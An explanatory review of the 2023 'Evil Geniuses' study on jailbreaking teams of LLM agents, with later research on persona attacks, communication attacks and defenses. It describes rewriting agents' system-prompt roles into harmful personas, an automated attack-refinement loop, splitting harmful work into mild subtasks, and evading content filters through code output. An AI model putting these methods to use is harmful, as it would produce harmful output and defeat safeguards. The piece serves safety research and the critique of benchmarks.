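# Evil Geniuses: red-teaming the safety of LLM-based multi-agent systems

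## What the 2023 paper tested and how its attack generator works

*Evil Geniuses: Delving into the Safety of LLM-based Agents* is a paper on the security of teams of language models. Yu Tian, Xiao Yang, Jingyuan Zhang, Yinpeng Dong and Hang Su, most of them at Tsinghua University, posted it in November 2023 and revised it in February 2024. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through safety training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Tian and colleagues tested whether models still refuse when several work as a team with assigned jobs, and concluded that teams comply with harmful requests more easily than single models. They varied the number of agents in the team, the role that the attacker tampers with, and the level of the attack (individual agents or the whole team). To do the tampering, they built a program, also called Evil Geniuses,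 that is itself a small team of language models.

### Teams of agents in 2023

An LLM-based agent is a language model with a role, instructions, and often tools such as a code interpreter, so that it can carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. A multi-agent framework is software that passes messages between several agents so that they can work on one job. In the frameworks of 2023, the agents were often copies of a single model. Each copy got its role, such as boss or tester, from its system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts.

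ChatDev, the framework that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, is a simulated software company described in *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023). A human client types a short request, such as one for a board game. The work then passes through four phases (designing, coding, testing and documenting), each a series of chats between two agents. One agent gives instructions, the other proposes solutions, and they talk until they agree.

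In the design phase, the chief executive and chief product officer decide what kind of program to make, and the chief executive and chief technology officer pick the programming language. The technology officer then instructs a programmer, who writes the code, and an art designer supplies the graphics. A reviewer reads the code and asks for changes, and a tester runs the program and reports bugs. Finally, the executives and the programmer write the manual. *Think-on-Process* (2024), a later paper that builds on ChatDev, lists seven roles. On 70 trial requests, a ChatDev run averaged about 46 messages, just under seven minutes and 30 US cents.

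In ChatDev, the executives decide what to build before the programmer joins. Qian and colleagues warned that the underlying models were "not fully tuned to be harmless" and that ChatDev did not check its own software for malicious file handling. They advised users to read the code before running it.

The other two frameworks in the study, CAMEL and MetaGPT, have different structures. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) introduced its framework as a way to get agents to cooperate with little human guidance. It is a dialogue in which an "AI user" gives instructions one after another and an "AI assistant" carries them out. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework closer to an assembly line, with five roles, from product manager to quality engineer, and fixed operating procedures copied from human software teams. Its agents post structured documents to a shared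 pool instead of chatting, and each starts work when the documents it depends on have arrived. Tian and colleagues varied the number of agents by using a single model, CAMEL's pair, MetaGPT's five and ChatDev's seven.

### Why a role description is a point of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Role-play is an old and persistent jailbreak method. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) illustrates it with a model that refuses a harmful question asked outright but answers the same question when it is asked within a persona. An agent framework already gives each of its models a persona, so an attacker only has to rewrite that persona. The result is an adversarial persona, a role description under which the agent keeps its job but drops its moral limits.

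This is worse because the role text sits in the system prompt. Developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*), in which system-level text outranks the user's messages, which outrank anything a tool returns. The hierarchy helps against a stranger who slips instructions into a web page, but not against someone who edits the system prompt, because the hostile text then has the highest rank.

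That text also contains some of the safeguards. According to CAMEL-AI's documentation for its framework, the assistant's standard prompt tells it to decline instructions it cannot carry out for moral or legal reasons. Anyone who can edit the prompt can delete that clause. The clause was never a strong barrier, since in one of CAMEL's published demonstrations an assistant playing a hacker answered instruction after instruction in a plan to take control of the world.

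ChatDev's prompts, reproduced in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), also show how the two levels of attack differ. Each prompt begins with a company description shared by all the agents, followed by the text for the agent's role and then the client's task. A system-level attack rewrites the description of the whole team so that every agent works for a company with bad intentions. An agent-level attack keeps the company description and rewrites the role descriptions of individual agents. To find out which parts matter most, Tian and colleagues also altered ChatDev's four phases one at a time, and did the same with five of its roles: the three executives, the programmer and the reviewer.

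### The formal model

Tian and colleagues describe a team as $N$ language models, each with its own system prompt, that share a history of messages. In notation close to that of ChatDev's designers, agent $i$ is $L_i^{P_i}$, the model $L_i$ running under the prompt $P_i$. After $t$ exchanges between an instructor and an assistant the history is

$$M_t = \langle (I_1, A_1), (I_2, A_2), \dots, (I_t, A_t) \rangle$$

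where $I_k$ is the instructor's $k$-th message and $A_k$ the assistant's reply. Every new message depends on the history so far and then becomes part of it. An attack is a transformation that takes a harmless history $M$ to a harmful one $M'$.

The attacker replaces one or more of the prompts $P_i$ with altered versions $P_i'$ and gives the team a harmful request. The agents then write the conversation $M'$ themselves. A single altered prompt can affect agents whose own prompts are intact because they read the conversation history, which includes the altered agent's messages.

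Tian and colleagues set two requirements for the altered prompts. First, the new role must still fit the team's work. ChatDev's chats depend on both partners doing their jobs and ending with a decision in the expected format, so a product officer that stops behaving like one may be useless to the attacker even if its output is harmful. Second, the alteration must be automatic. Writing jailbreaks by hand takes a lot of labor and a good knowledge of the target, and a framework with seven roles requires seven times the labor.

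### A fixed template and a three-role generator

To test the effect of the number of agents, Tian and colleagues wrote a jailbreak template by hand instead of using their generator, and applied it to the system role of the single models and of each framework. Keeping the attack fixed makes sense for this test because any difference in the results should then come from the target rather than the prompt. A fixed template is less useful for comparing roles. A template written without regard to what a product officer or a reviewer does will suit some roles better than others, so the results would reflect how well it fits each role as well as how vulnerable the role is.

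For roles and levels they therefore used Evil Geniuses, which they present as a Red-Blue exercise, after the military practice of setting an attacking team against a defending one. Three agents take part:

1. The *prompt writer* receives the original role description and rewrites it into a harmful version.
2. The *suitability reviewer* compares the new version with the original and checks that the altered agent could still do its part of the team's work. If not, the text goes back to the writer.
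3. The *toxicity tester* tries the new version on the target and checks whether the target now complies with harmful requests. If it still refuses, the text goes back to the writer.

The loop repeats until a version passes both checks or the permitted rounds run out. Passing both is difficult because the large changes that most easily make a role harmful also tend to make it less recognizable.

Tian and colleagues removed parts to see what each contributes, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack works. Here an attack counts as working if the target did not refuse (non-rejection), even if its output was harmless.

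| Version of the generator | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-4 alone | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer only | 52.88% | 37.50% | 40.28% |
| Writer and reviewer, no tester | 54.17% | 44.44% | 47.22% |
| Writer and tester, no reviewer | 93.06% | 61.11% | 76.39% |
| Full loop | 97.50% | 68.06% | 93.06% |

The tester contributes most to the attack's success. Without it, the success rate on ChatDev falls by almost 46 percentage points, to a level not far above that of the writer alone. Removing the reviewer lowers success by 17 points on ChatDev but only 4 on GPT-3.5 and 7 on GPT-4, as expected if the reviewer keeps the role compatible with a team, since a model on its own has no team to disrupt. The small differences are less reliable. All four ChatDev figures are whole fractions of 72, as they would be if the test set had 72 requests. In that case, the writer with a reviewer succeeded on five more requests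 than the writer alone.

The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of the tester's feedback from the effect of the extra attempts it gives the writer. A writer that can retry until something works will do better even if it learns nothing from its failures, and the ablation has no version in which the writer gets the same number of attempts without the feedback. Wallace and colleagues ran roughly that comparison in 2026 on a different task, getting a model to break an instruction in its system prompt. More independent attempts raised the success rate, and the same number of attempts made in sequence, with the attacker seeing each result, raised it further. Both effects therefore probably contribute to the tester's 46 points, in unknown proportions.

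### What the attacker has to control

The threat model, meaning the assumption about who the attacker is and what they can change, is demanding because it requires an attacker who can rewrite system prompts. An ordinary user of a deployed product usually cannot, because the company that runs the product writes those prompts and keeps them on its own servers. The assumption fits a dishonest operator, an intruder in the operator's systems, or a supplier of ready-made role descriptions. It also fits anyone who downloads an open framework such as ChatDev and runs it with paid access to a commercial model, which was probably the most realistic case in 2023. Such a person can read and edit everything about the team of agents but needs no access to the model's inner workings, and in that sense the attack is black-box. The experiments measure whether the model provider's safety training holds up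 when the person deploying the model is hostile. They provide much less evidence about what a customer could do to a well-run service.

Attacks are harder when the attacker can only send queries. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated teams in which a coordinator reads the user's query, picks a specialist agent and may reword the query before passing it on. The attacker could neither see nor change any system prompt and was trying to steal one. Because of the coordinator, two established methods for attacking single models, PAIR and Tree of Attacks, reached the intended specialist in only 12 to 36 percent of cases and extracted its prompt in at most 11 percent. An attacker model trained specifically for such teams reached the specialist almost every time and extracted the prompt in 62 to 89 percent of cases,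 so someone with the means to train an attacker can overcome this obstacle. Other work on teams starts from an honest user and an agent compromised by an outsider.

The boundary between user and operator has since blurred in personal assistant agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw builds its system prompt from files that describe its personality, values, memory and habits, and its owner can edit them. In *CONTRA*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) searched automatically for innocent-looking edits that would lead such an agent to take harmful actions nobody had requested. They used simulated tools and, in the main experiment, Google's Gemma 4 model. They found a working configuration for 39.2 percent of 1,590 harmful actions, and a separate judge model rated only 8.2 percent of the successful configurations as malicious. Rewriting an agent's role is now normal for ordinary users, and it can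 cause harm without any attacker. Role text is therefore a broader safety concern than the 2023 threat model suggests, though *CONTRA* tested single agents and not teams.

### Automated red teaming since then

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Evil Geniuses belongs to an early stage of automated red teaming. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the move from test cases written by people to programs like PAIR, in which one model repeatedly refines its attack on another, and Tree of Attacks, which explores several lines of attack at once. These programs, like the 2023 generator, change only the attacking model's prompts, not the model itself.

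By late 2026 the strongest attackers were models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many attacks and training reinforces those that earn a reward. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest example. Wallace and colleagues trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, so each side's progress made the other's task harder. They then used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to attacks. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers did. Its threat model is far stricter than the one from 2023. The attacker may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. This validity check is similar to the suitability reviewer, but it tests for realism instead of fit. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also trains attacker and defender together, on tasks where agents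 use tools. The training loop in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) still divides the labor, keeping the source of the goals, the attacker, the target and the scorer separate.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested which model should do each job in the attack loop. It split the loop into criticism, which works out why an attack failed, and proposal, which writes the next one. Attacks succeeded 57.3 percent of the time with a separate critic and a separate proposer, the arrangement closest to Evil Geniuses. The success rate rose to 63.2 percent when the target explained the failure and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. It dropped to 46.2 percent when the target had to write the next attack as well, partly because the target refused much more often. The target's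 explanation seems to be useful because the target still has the full context of what it read and did, which an outside critic has to reconstruct from a transcript.

Training an attacker model takes a lot of compute, and according to *Agent Against Agent* (2026), many trained attackers work poorly on models they did not train against. GPT-Red avoids this second problem by training against varied opponents, but this takes about as much compute as fine-tuning a frontier model. *Agent Against Agent* instead proposes PIMiner, a system that searches for attacks with prompts, as the 2023 paper did, but also keeps a record of what it learned from earlier targets.

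## What the paper found and how far its numbers reach

Tian and colleagues ran their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023. Both are long out of date, so the success rates below are only of historical interest. The comparison between a model alone and the same model in a team is still worth examining, because the claim that teams are less safe depends on it.

### The requests and the three measures

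The attacks used two sets of harmful requests. The first, AdvBench, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes it as 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions. The released set has 520, many of which overlap. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions.

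Tian and colleagues objected to this repetition and assembled a second set of 72 requests in 12 categories. Malicious code is the largest, with ten requests. The others, including financial crime, fake news, self-harm and "AI rebellion", have five to seven each. Many of the requests are for a program or a guide, which suits a team that makes software and writes its manuals. Some are not clearly harmful. One AI-rebellion request is for a guide to making AIs self-aware, which a model could answer with harmless speculation. Other test sets have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten "political activities" requests from another jailbreak study and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

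Besides non-rejection, Tian and colleagues measured the shares of requests that led to partly harmful output (partial harmfulness) and fully harmful output (full harmfulness). For AdvBench, they reported only non-rejection. AdvBench's designers used a stricter standard, which required the model to make a reasonable attempt at the task.

Non-rejection can greatly overstate an attack's success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases when any answer without refusal phrases counted as a success, but in 2.7 percent when a judge model scored how specific and convincing the answer was. On one of the models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. A ChatDev team that responds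 to a harmful request with a useless program would also count as not refusing. Full harmfulness is therefore the better guide to what an attacker gains.

### Teams compared with single models

Tian and colleagues used the hand-written template for this comparison. The table gives AdvBench results as percentages and results on the 72 requests mostly as counts.

| Target | AdvBench, not refused | Not refused, of 72 | Partly harmful, of 72 | Fully harmful, of 72 |
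|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 95.19% | 64 | 30 | 11 (15.28%) |
| CAMEL (2 agents), GPT-3.5 | 96.92% | 68 | 25 | 21 (29.17%) |
| MetaGPT (5 agents), GPT-3.5 | 97.31% | 71 | 34 | 23 (31.94%) |
| ChatDev (7 agents), GPT-3.5 | 100.00% | 71 | 37 | 29 (40.28%) |
| GPT-4 alone | 56.15% | 44 | 22 | 15 (20.83%) |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 81.92% | 63 | 31 | 28 (38.89%) |

Fully harmful output rises with the size of the team. Tian and colleagues gave three reasons: a team contains several roles, some more vulnerable than others; its many conversations give an attack more opportunities; and one jailbroken agent can lead the others to comply, which they called a domino effect (a "butterfly effect" in the first version of the paper).

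The sample of 72 requests is small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests of this size. It recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95 percent Wilson interval for full harmfulness is 9 to 25 percent for GPT-3.5 alone and 30 to 52 percent for ChatDev on the same model, a gap too large to be sampling noise. The GPT-4 intervals, 13 to 32 percent alone and 28 to 50 percent in ChatDev, overlap slightly, so that gap is less certain. The three frameworks' intervals overlap so much that their ranking could be due to chance.

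Even if the gap between CAMEL and ChatDev is real, the number of agents may not be the cause, because that number changed only when the framework did. ChatDev has five more agents than CAMEL, but it also differs in its prompts, division of labor and kind of output. Separating these effects would require running the same framework with two, five and seven agents.

CAMEL is also an exception on partial harmfulness, with 25 requests against 30 for GPT-3.5 alone, although Tian and colleagues wrote that teams scored higher on both harmfulness measures. If the partial count includes the fully harmful outputs, CAMEL's pair of agents produced harmful output of any kind less often than the single model, but if it doesn't, the pair did so more often, on 46 requests against 41.

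A team can produce more fully harmful output than a model alone by refusing fewer requests or by answering more completely. Counting only the requests that were not refused roughly separates the two. GPT-3.5 alone produced fully harmful output for 11 of its 64 non-refused requests, or 17 percent. In ChatDev the figure was 29 of 71, or 41 percent. GPT-3.5 alone refused only eight requests, so fewer refusals can explain very little of the increase in fully harmful output, and most of it came from more complete answers. With GPT-4 the share rose less, from 34 to 44 percent, and the drop in refusals explains about half of the increase in fully harmful output.

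ChatDev gives fuller answers to harmless requests too. Qian and colleagues tested it on ordinary software tasks and found that it wrote about 144 lines of code per program, compared with 70 for a single-agent tool, and that its agents often added features nobody had requested. A team that does more thorough work will also do more thorough harmful work once it complies. This risk is real but separate from the risk that teams are easier to talk out of refusing, and better refusal training for agents would address only the second.

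Differences in output make the scoring harder as well. A single model returns a chat reply, while ChatDev returns a folder of code and a manual, and a rater may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues write the measured success rate as

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the rater recognizes, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the rater is right 80 percent of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the mistakes run in different directions. Mistakes are common on answers that are not plain refusals. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic judges with human ratings. On a set without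 refusals, the judge from the widely used JailbreakBench was wrong about 35 percent of the answers it called successful.

### Twice as many steps

Tian and colleagues allowed a single agent five steps to produce a successful attack and a team ten. As with the generator's retries, the extra attempts alone could raise the success rate. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

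$$1-(1-p)^K$$

The effect can be very large. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 requests with an ordinary randomness setting. According to their judge model, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when sent each request once, but gave at least one for half of the requests when sent each 100 times.

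To see what the extra steps could do in the 2023 comparison, treat five steps as one try and ten as two. GPT-4 alone did not refuse 61.11 percent of the requests, so it failed on 38.89 percent. With two independent tries, non-rejection would be

$$1-0.3889^2 \approx 84.9\%$$

ChatDev with GPT-4 had a non-refusal rate of 87.50 percent, or 63 outputs. A calculation that doubles the number of steps predicts 61. The same calculation predicts that the rate of fully harmful outputs would rise from 20.83 percent to about 37.3 percent, or 27 outputs. The observed rate was 38.89 percent, or 28 outputs.

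For GPT-3.5, the calculation predicts about 20 fully harmful outputs. CAMEL produced 21 and MetaGPT 23, so the extra steps could account for nearly all of CAMEL's increase over the single model and most of MetaGPT's. ChatDev produced 29, so they could account for only about half of its increase.

This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that the five-step limit applied to the single models in the comparison, and it treats steps as independent, although each message in a conversation responds to the ones before it. A team that builds on earlier messages might gain more from five extra steps than the formula predicts. The gain might also be much smaller, because the formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If some requests always succeed and the rest never do, doubling the steps changes nothing. Testing the single models with ten steps would have settled whether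 the extra steps explain the difference. Without that control, the GPT-4 results are weak evidence that teams as such are less safe, and the best evidence is ChatDev's lead on GPT-3.5.

### Attacks on the whole team and on single roles

For the remaining experiments Tian and colleagues used prompts from their generator and altered different parts of ChatDev.

| Altered part of ChatDev | Not refused, of 72 | Fully harmful, of 72 |
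|---|---|---|
| Whole team (system-level attack) | 70 (97.22%) | 31 (43.06%) |
| Role descriptions (agent-level attack) | 67 (93.06%) | 20 (27.78%) |
| Design stage | 65 (90.28%) | 25 (34.72%) |
| Coding stage | 53 (73.61%) | 17 (23.61%) |
| Testing stage | 0 | 0 |
| Documenting stage | 0 | 0 |
| Chief product officer | 58 (80.56%) | 15 (20.83%) |
| Chief executive | 54 (75.00%) | 12 (16.67%) |
| Chief technology officer | 49 (68.06%) | 13 (18.06%) |
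| Programmer | 5 (6.94%) | 1 (1.39%) |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 |

The system-level attack did slightly better than the agent-level attack on non-rejection and clearly better, by 11 requests, on full harmfulness. Tian and colleagues attribute this to agents following the character of the organization they belong to. They therefore also expected a company description with good values to restrain its agents.

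The generator added little at this level. The hand-written template, also applied to the whole team, produced 71 non-refusals and 29 fully harmful outputs, while the generated prompts produced 70 and 31. In the first version of the paper, the two attacks had identical figures on all three measures. The second version changed the figures for the generated attack. Neither version supports the claim that an automatic generator is much more dangerous than a generic template once the attacker can rewrite the company description. The generator was more useful against GPT-4 alone, where it got 49 non-refusals and the template got 44.

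The results for single roles are the best evidence for the domino effect. When only the product officer's prompt was hostile, the team still produced 15 fully harmful outputs, even though the programmer's prompt was unaltered. According to Tian and colleagues, the altered agent either gradually shifts its partners' values through conversation or breaks a harmful job into subtasks that look mild enough for the others to accept.

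ChatDev's design makes the second route easy. According to Qian and colleagues, agents see the full conversation only within a phase, and only the agreed solutions pass to later phases. A programmer therefore receives the product officer's decision as settled, without the discussion behind it. The programmer's safety training may then be intact but have nothing suspicious to react to. Telling the two routes apart would require rating each agent's messages separately, as well as the finished product.

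Compromising a single agent also did much less damage than compromising the whole team. Altering one executive produced 12 to 15 fully harmful outputs, close to the 11 that GPT-3.5 produced alone under the template. The comparison is rough because the two attacks used different prompts, but it suggests that a team with one compromised member may be little worse than one compromised model.

### Rank or order of speaking

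Tian and colleagues concluded that an agent's influence is proportional to its rank, and compared this to hierarchies in human societies. The executives had far more influence than the programmer and reviewer. But the product officer had more influence than the chief executive, and the technology officer produced one more fully harmful output than the chief executive. These differences are too small to order the executives by influence, so they can't support a rule of proportional influence.

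Rank is also hard to separate from timing in ChatDev, since the executives speak first. The documenting stage provides a partial test because executives also take part in it, at the end of the process. Altering that stage had no effect on any of the 72 requests, which fits an explanation based on speaking order better than one based on rank. An agent of any rank that acts early decides what the others will work on.

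Which agent gives the instructions may also matter. Altering the programmer alone produced five non-refusals, while altering the whole coding stage, in which the technology officer instructs the programmer, produced 53. An altered programmer can do little if an unaltered technology officer never passes on the harmful task.

Likewise, the zeros for the reviewer, testing and documenting may show only that earlier agents with intact prompts had already refused, leaving the altered agent no harmful program to work on. Most of these refusals probably came in the coding stage. When only that stage was hostile, 53 requests got through, so the honest design stage can have stopped at most 19. The zeros would then measure the caution of the honest coders rather than what a hostile reviewer could do to an existing program. A fairer test would start each altered agent at its own stage with work that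 the earlier agents had accepted.

ChatDev's reviewers also have limited influence in ordinary use. Qian and colleagues stopped its process at different points and scored the software's overall quality from 0 to 1. Code review raised the score only from 0.369 to 0.372, and testing then raised it to 0.395. Other frameworks may give more power to agents that act late in the process, such as the ability to run or publish code.

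Even taken at face value, a zero in 72 does not show that an attack never works. The usual standard error for a success rate $\hat\theta$ on $N$ requests,

$$\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N},$$

is zero when $\hat\theta$ is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. Bowyer and colleagues give this as one of the formula's failures. The Wilson interval for 0 of 72 runs up to 5 percent.

### Whether teams are harder to monitor

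Tian and colleagues also claimed that harmful output from teams is stealthier. A team can deliver it as a program, a document or an image, and can spread the harmful steps over many exchanges, so a filter built to read chat replies may miss it.

Tian and colleagues' main evidence comes from GPT-4. OpenAI's content filter accounted for most of its blocked answers, replacing the text with a notice. Far fewer requests failed in ChatDev, and the researchers inferred from the agents' outputs that writing programs and documents had got around the filter. The GPT-4 figures therefore measure the model and the filter together, so a team of agents that evades the filter would look less safe even if its model were no more willing to comply.

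Stealth is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The ten-step limit alone would produce almost the same rise in non-refusals. A direct test would put the same harmful content through the filter as a chat reply and as a program, and compare how often the filter catches each.

Evil Geniuses also suggests that stronger models may be more harmful inside a team, because when ChatDev did not refuse a request, its output was fully harmful more often with GPT-4 (44 percent) than with GPT-3.5 (41 percent). That difference is negligible. The gap is wider for the single models, at 34 percent for GPT-4 and 17 percent for GPT-3.5, which points to GPT-4's greater ability with or without a team.

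### The proposed defenses

Tian and colleagues proposed three defenses but did not test them. The first, a filter for system roles, would catch adversarial personas before the agents start work. Under the paper's threat model, this filter would have to run on the model provider's servers, since anyone who runs a private copy of ChatDev can delete a built-in filter. It would probably stop the hand-written template, which is openly malicious, but subtler role text, such as the innocent-looking edits in *CONTRA*, is harder to catch.

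Evil Geniuses also calls for safety training at several levels, including teams as well as individual models. In ChatDev, a harmful instruction reaches the programmer agent from another agent, so a model would need to learn when to refuse other agents. This is difficult if the instruction looks harmless by itself, and an agent that often questions the others would slow down ordinary work.

The third proposal is to filter every form of output, including code and images. This deals most directly with harm split into mild subtasks, provided that the filter examines the assembled product and not just the separate messages. Because ChatDev works in sequence, Tian and colleagues advised stopping attacks at the start of the process. In later experiments, the late stages proved the most dangerous, so guarding only the early stages could leave the more dangerous ones unprotected.

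## Later tests of personas, rank and stage of work

The 2023 experiments left open whether one hostile agent corrupts its partners and whether an agent's influence comes from its rank or from when it acts. Later studies are relevant to both questions, though most used different kinds of attack.

### Dark personality traits

The earliest follow-up appeared in January 2024, two months after Evil Geniuses. In *PsySafe*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents personality traits based on the dark side of six dimensions that psychologists use to describe human morality. They put the traits into the agents' system prompts, the user's message, or both. They tested CAMEL, MetaGPT, AutoGen and AutoGPT, all running on GPT-3.5. AutoGen lets developers set up conversations between agents, and AutoGPT is an early program in which a model sets its own goals and works toward them.

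The 859 tasks consisted of 659 dangerous requests and 200 ordinary ones, which tested whether an agent with a hostile personality would give dangerous answers to harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues measured process danger, the share of tasks on which any agent acts dangerously at any point, even if it later corrects itself. They also measured joint danger, the share on which all the agents act dangerously in the same round. The table gives the results of the combined attack, which altered both the system prompts and the user's message. MetaGPT and AutoGPT ran for only one round.

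| Framework | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger, first to third round | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, first to third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 98.0% | 40.3% to 28.1% | 96.8% | 32.3% to 24.4% |
| AutoGen | 100.0% | 51.0% to 41.3% | 97.7% | 13.6% to 7.5% |
| MetaGPT | 57.0% | 2.1% | 80.8% | 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | 94.9% | 66.8% | 95.3% | 73.6% |

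In CAMEL and AutoGen, joint danger fell from round to round, though it should have risen if a corrupted agent were gradually winning over the others. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to dangerous content building up in the conversation until it triggers the models' safety training. An extra test on a smaller set of 125 tasks fits this explanation. When they repeated the attack text after every agent's turn, joint danger on dangerous tasks fell from 44.6 percent in the first round to 3.1 percent in the third, while on safe tasks it stayed above 60 percent.

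The domino effect therefore isn't automatic, and a long conversation can give agents time to recover. But the fall in joint danger doesn't rule the effect out, because a single agent's refusal is enough to end joint danger. By then the team has already produced the harmful output of the first round. The combined attack also reached agents directly, through their prompts and the user's message, so it is a poor test of whether one agent corrupts another.

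The exceptions included Vicuna-13b, a small open model, whose joint danger rose from 76.6 to 90.0 percent on safe tasks and from 60.0 to 70.8 percent on dangerous ones. Joint danger also rose for Gemini Pro on safe tasks and for an early GPT-4 on dangerous ones, but by only two tasks each, which could easily be chance. When the attack changed only the system prompts, as in Evil Geniuses, joint danger on safe tasks rose from 10 of 60 in the first round to 13 in the third. Only Vicuna's increase is clear, and it suggests that recovery depends on the model having enough safety training to trigger.

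### Filters, a police agent and a doctor agent

Evil Geniuses proposed defenses without testing them. Zhang and colleagues tested four on AutoGen, using the smaller set of tasks. Two of them, GPT-4 and Llama Guard (a model trained to detect unsafe text), filtered the user's message. The other two were extra agents. A "police" agent criticizes dangerous output after it appears. Before the team starts, each agent answers a questionnaire about dark personality traits, and if its score is too high, a "doctor" agent rewrites its system prompt and the agent takes the test again.

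| Defense | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger, third round | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 filter, attack includes a simple jailbreak | 100.0% | 40.0% | 89.2% | 26.2% |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
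| Police agent | 100.0% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% |

The GPT-4 filter caught 95 percent of the attacks on dangerous tasks, but only 6 percent once the attack text included a simple jailbreak aimed at the filter. The police agent reduced joint danger but left process danger unchanged, as expected, because it acts only after the first dangerous message. Rewriting the roles worked best by a wide margin on safe tasks. On dangerous tasks, only the GPT-4 filter did better, and only when the attack lacked the jailbreak. The doctor's results support the 2023 idea of checking system roles before the agents start work.

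The doctor depends on a questionnaire that is only a rough guide to behavior. On dangerous tasks, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo scored about 100 out of 108 for dark traits but acted dangerously 31 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 agents scored 83 and acted dangerously 98 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also saw dangerous behavior from agents with safe scores. Anyone who controls the whole deployment, as the 2023 attacker does, can also remove the doctor.

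### Position in the team

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) left every role description intact and altered the messages that one victim agent received. In AutoGen teams where all agents could talk to each other, they tried to make the team give an altered answer to biology questions. They succeeded in 43.9 percent of cases when the victim was the second speaker and 95.3 percent when it was the third. In a tree-shaped team, where junior agents report to senior ones, the rates were 40.7 percent for a junior victim and 67.4 percent for a senior one. Position hardly mattered on programming tasks, because almost every attempt worked.

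They then tried to get ChatDev to add an unrequested function to ordinary programs. Targeting the chief product officer or the chief executive never worked on any of three sets of tasks. Targeting the chief technology officer worked in 45 to 56 percent of cases, and targeting the programmer in 60 to 69 percent. This nearly reverses the 2023 results, in which the product officer had the most influence of any single role and the programmer almost none. He and colleagues attribute the zeros to ChatDev's fixed goals and output formats for each phase, which leave the executives little room to pass on anything else. The attack succeeded in 76 to 100 percent of cases on MetaGPT, which they describe as a simple chain without a correction mechanism, whichever agent they targeted.

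*MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies position through the shape of the network. It automatically built five-agent teams for seven fields, including healthcare and finance, and tested an attack that first learns each agent's role and connections. Information about roles did not make the attack succeed more often. By the eighth round, it worked in 96.4 percent of cases with that information and 99.5 percent without it. It did make the harmful output fit the agents' jobs better, raising a score for consistency with the role from 82 to 95. Information about the network also left the success rate unchanged but roughly doubled a score for harmful cooperation.

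Zhu and colleagues found hierarchical teams the most vulnerable and chains the safest, while He and colleagues found chains the most vulnerable. The two studies probably measured different things. He and colleagues judged their communication attack by the team's final output, and in a chain, everything that reaches later agents passes through the victim. Zhu and colleagues' measure in *MASTER* seems to count how many agents send harmful messages. Its first-round rates never exceed 20 percent, which would make sense if only the first of five agents had spoken by then. A chain can therefore slow an attack's spread and still let one well-placed agent control the result.

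The *MASTER* rates also rise over the rounds, from 20 to nearly 100 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 5 to 28 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is consistent with a domino effect but doesn't establish one, because each agent's input includes the original task, which here contains the attack. Agents could have complied with the attacker directly, without influence from their partners.

### Harmless requests and hidden malicious code

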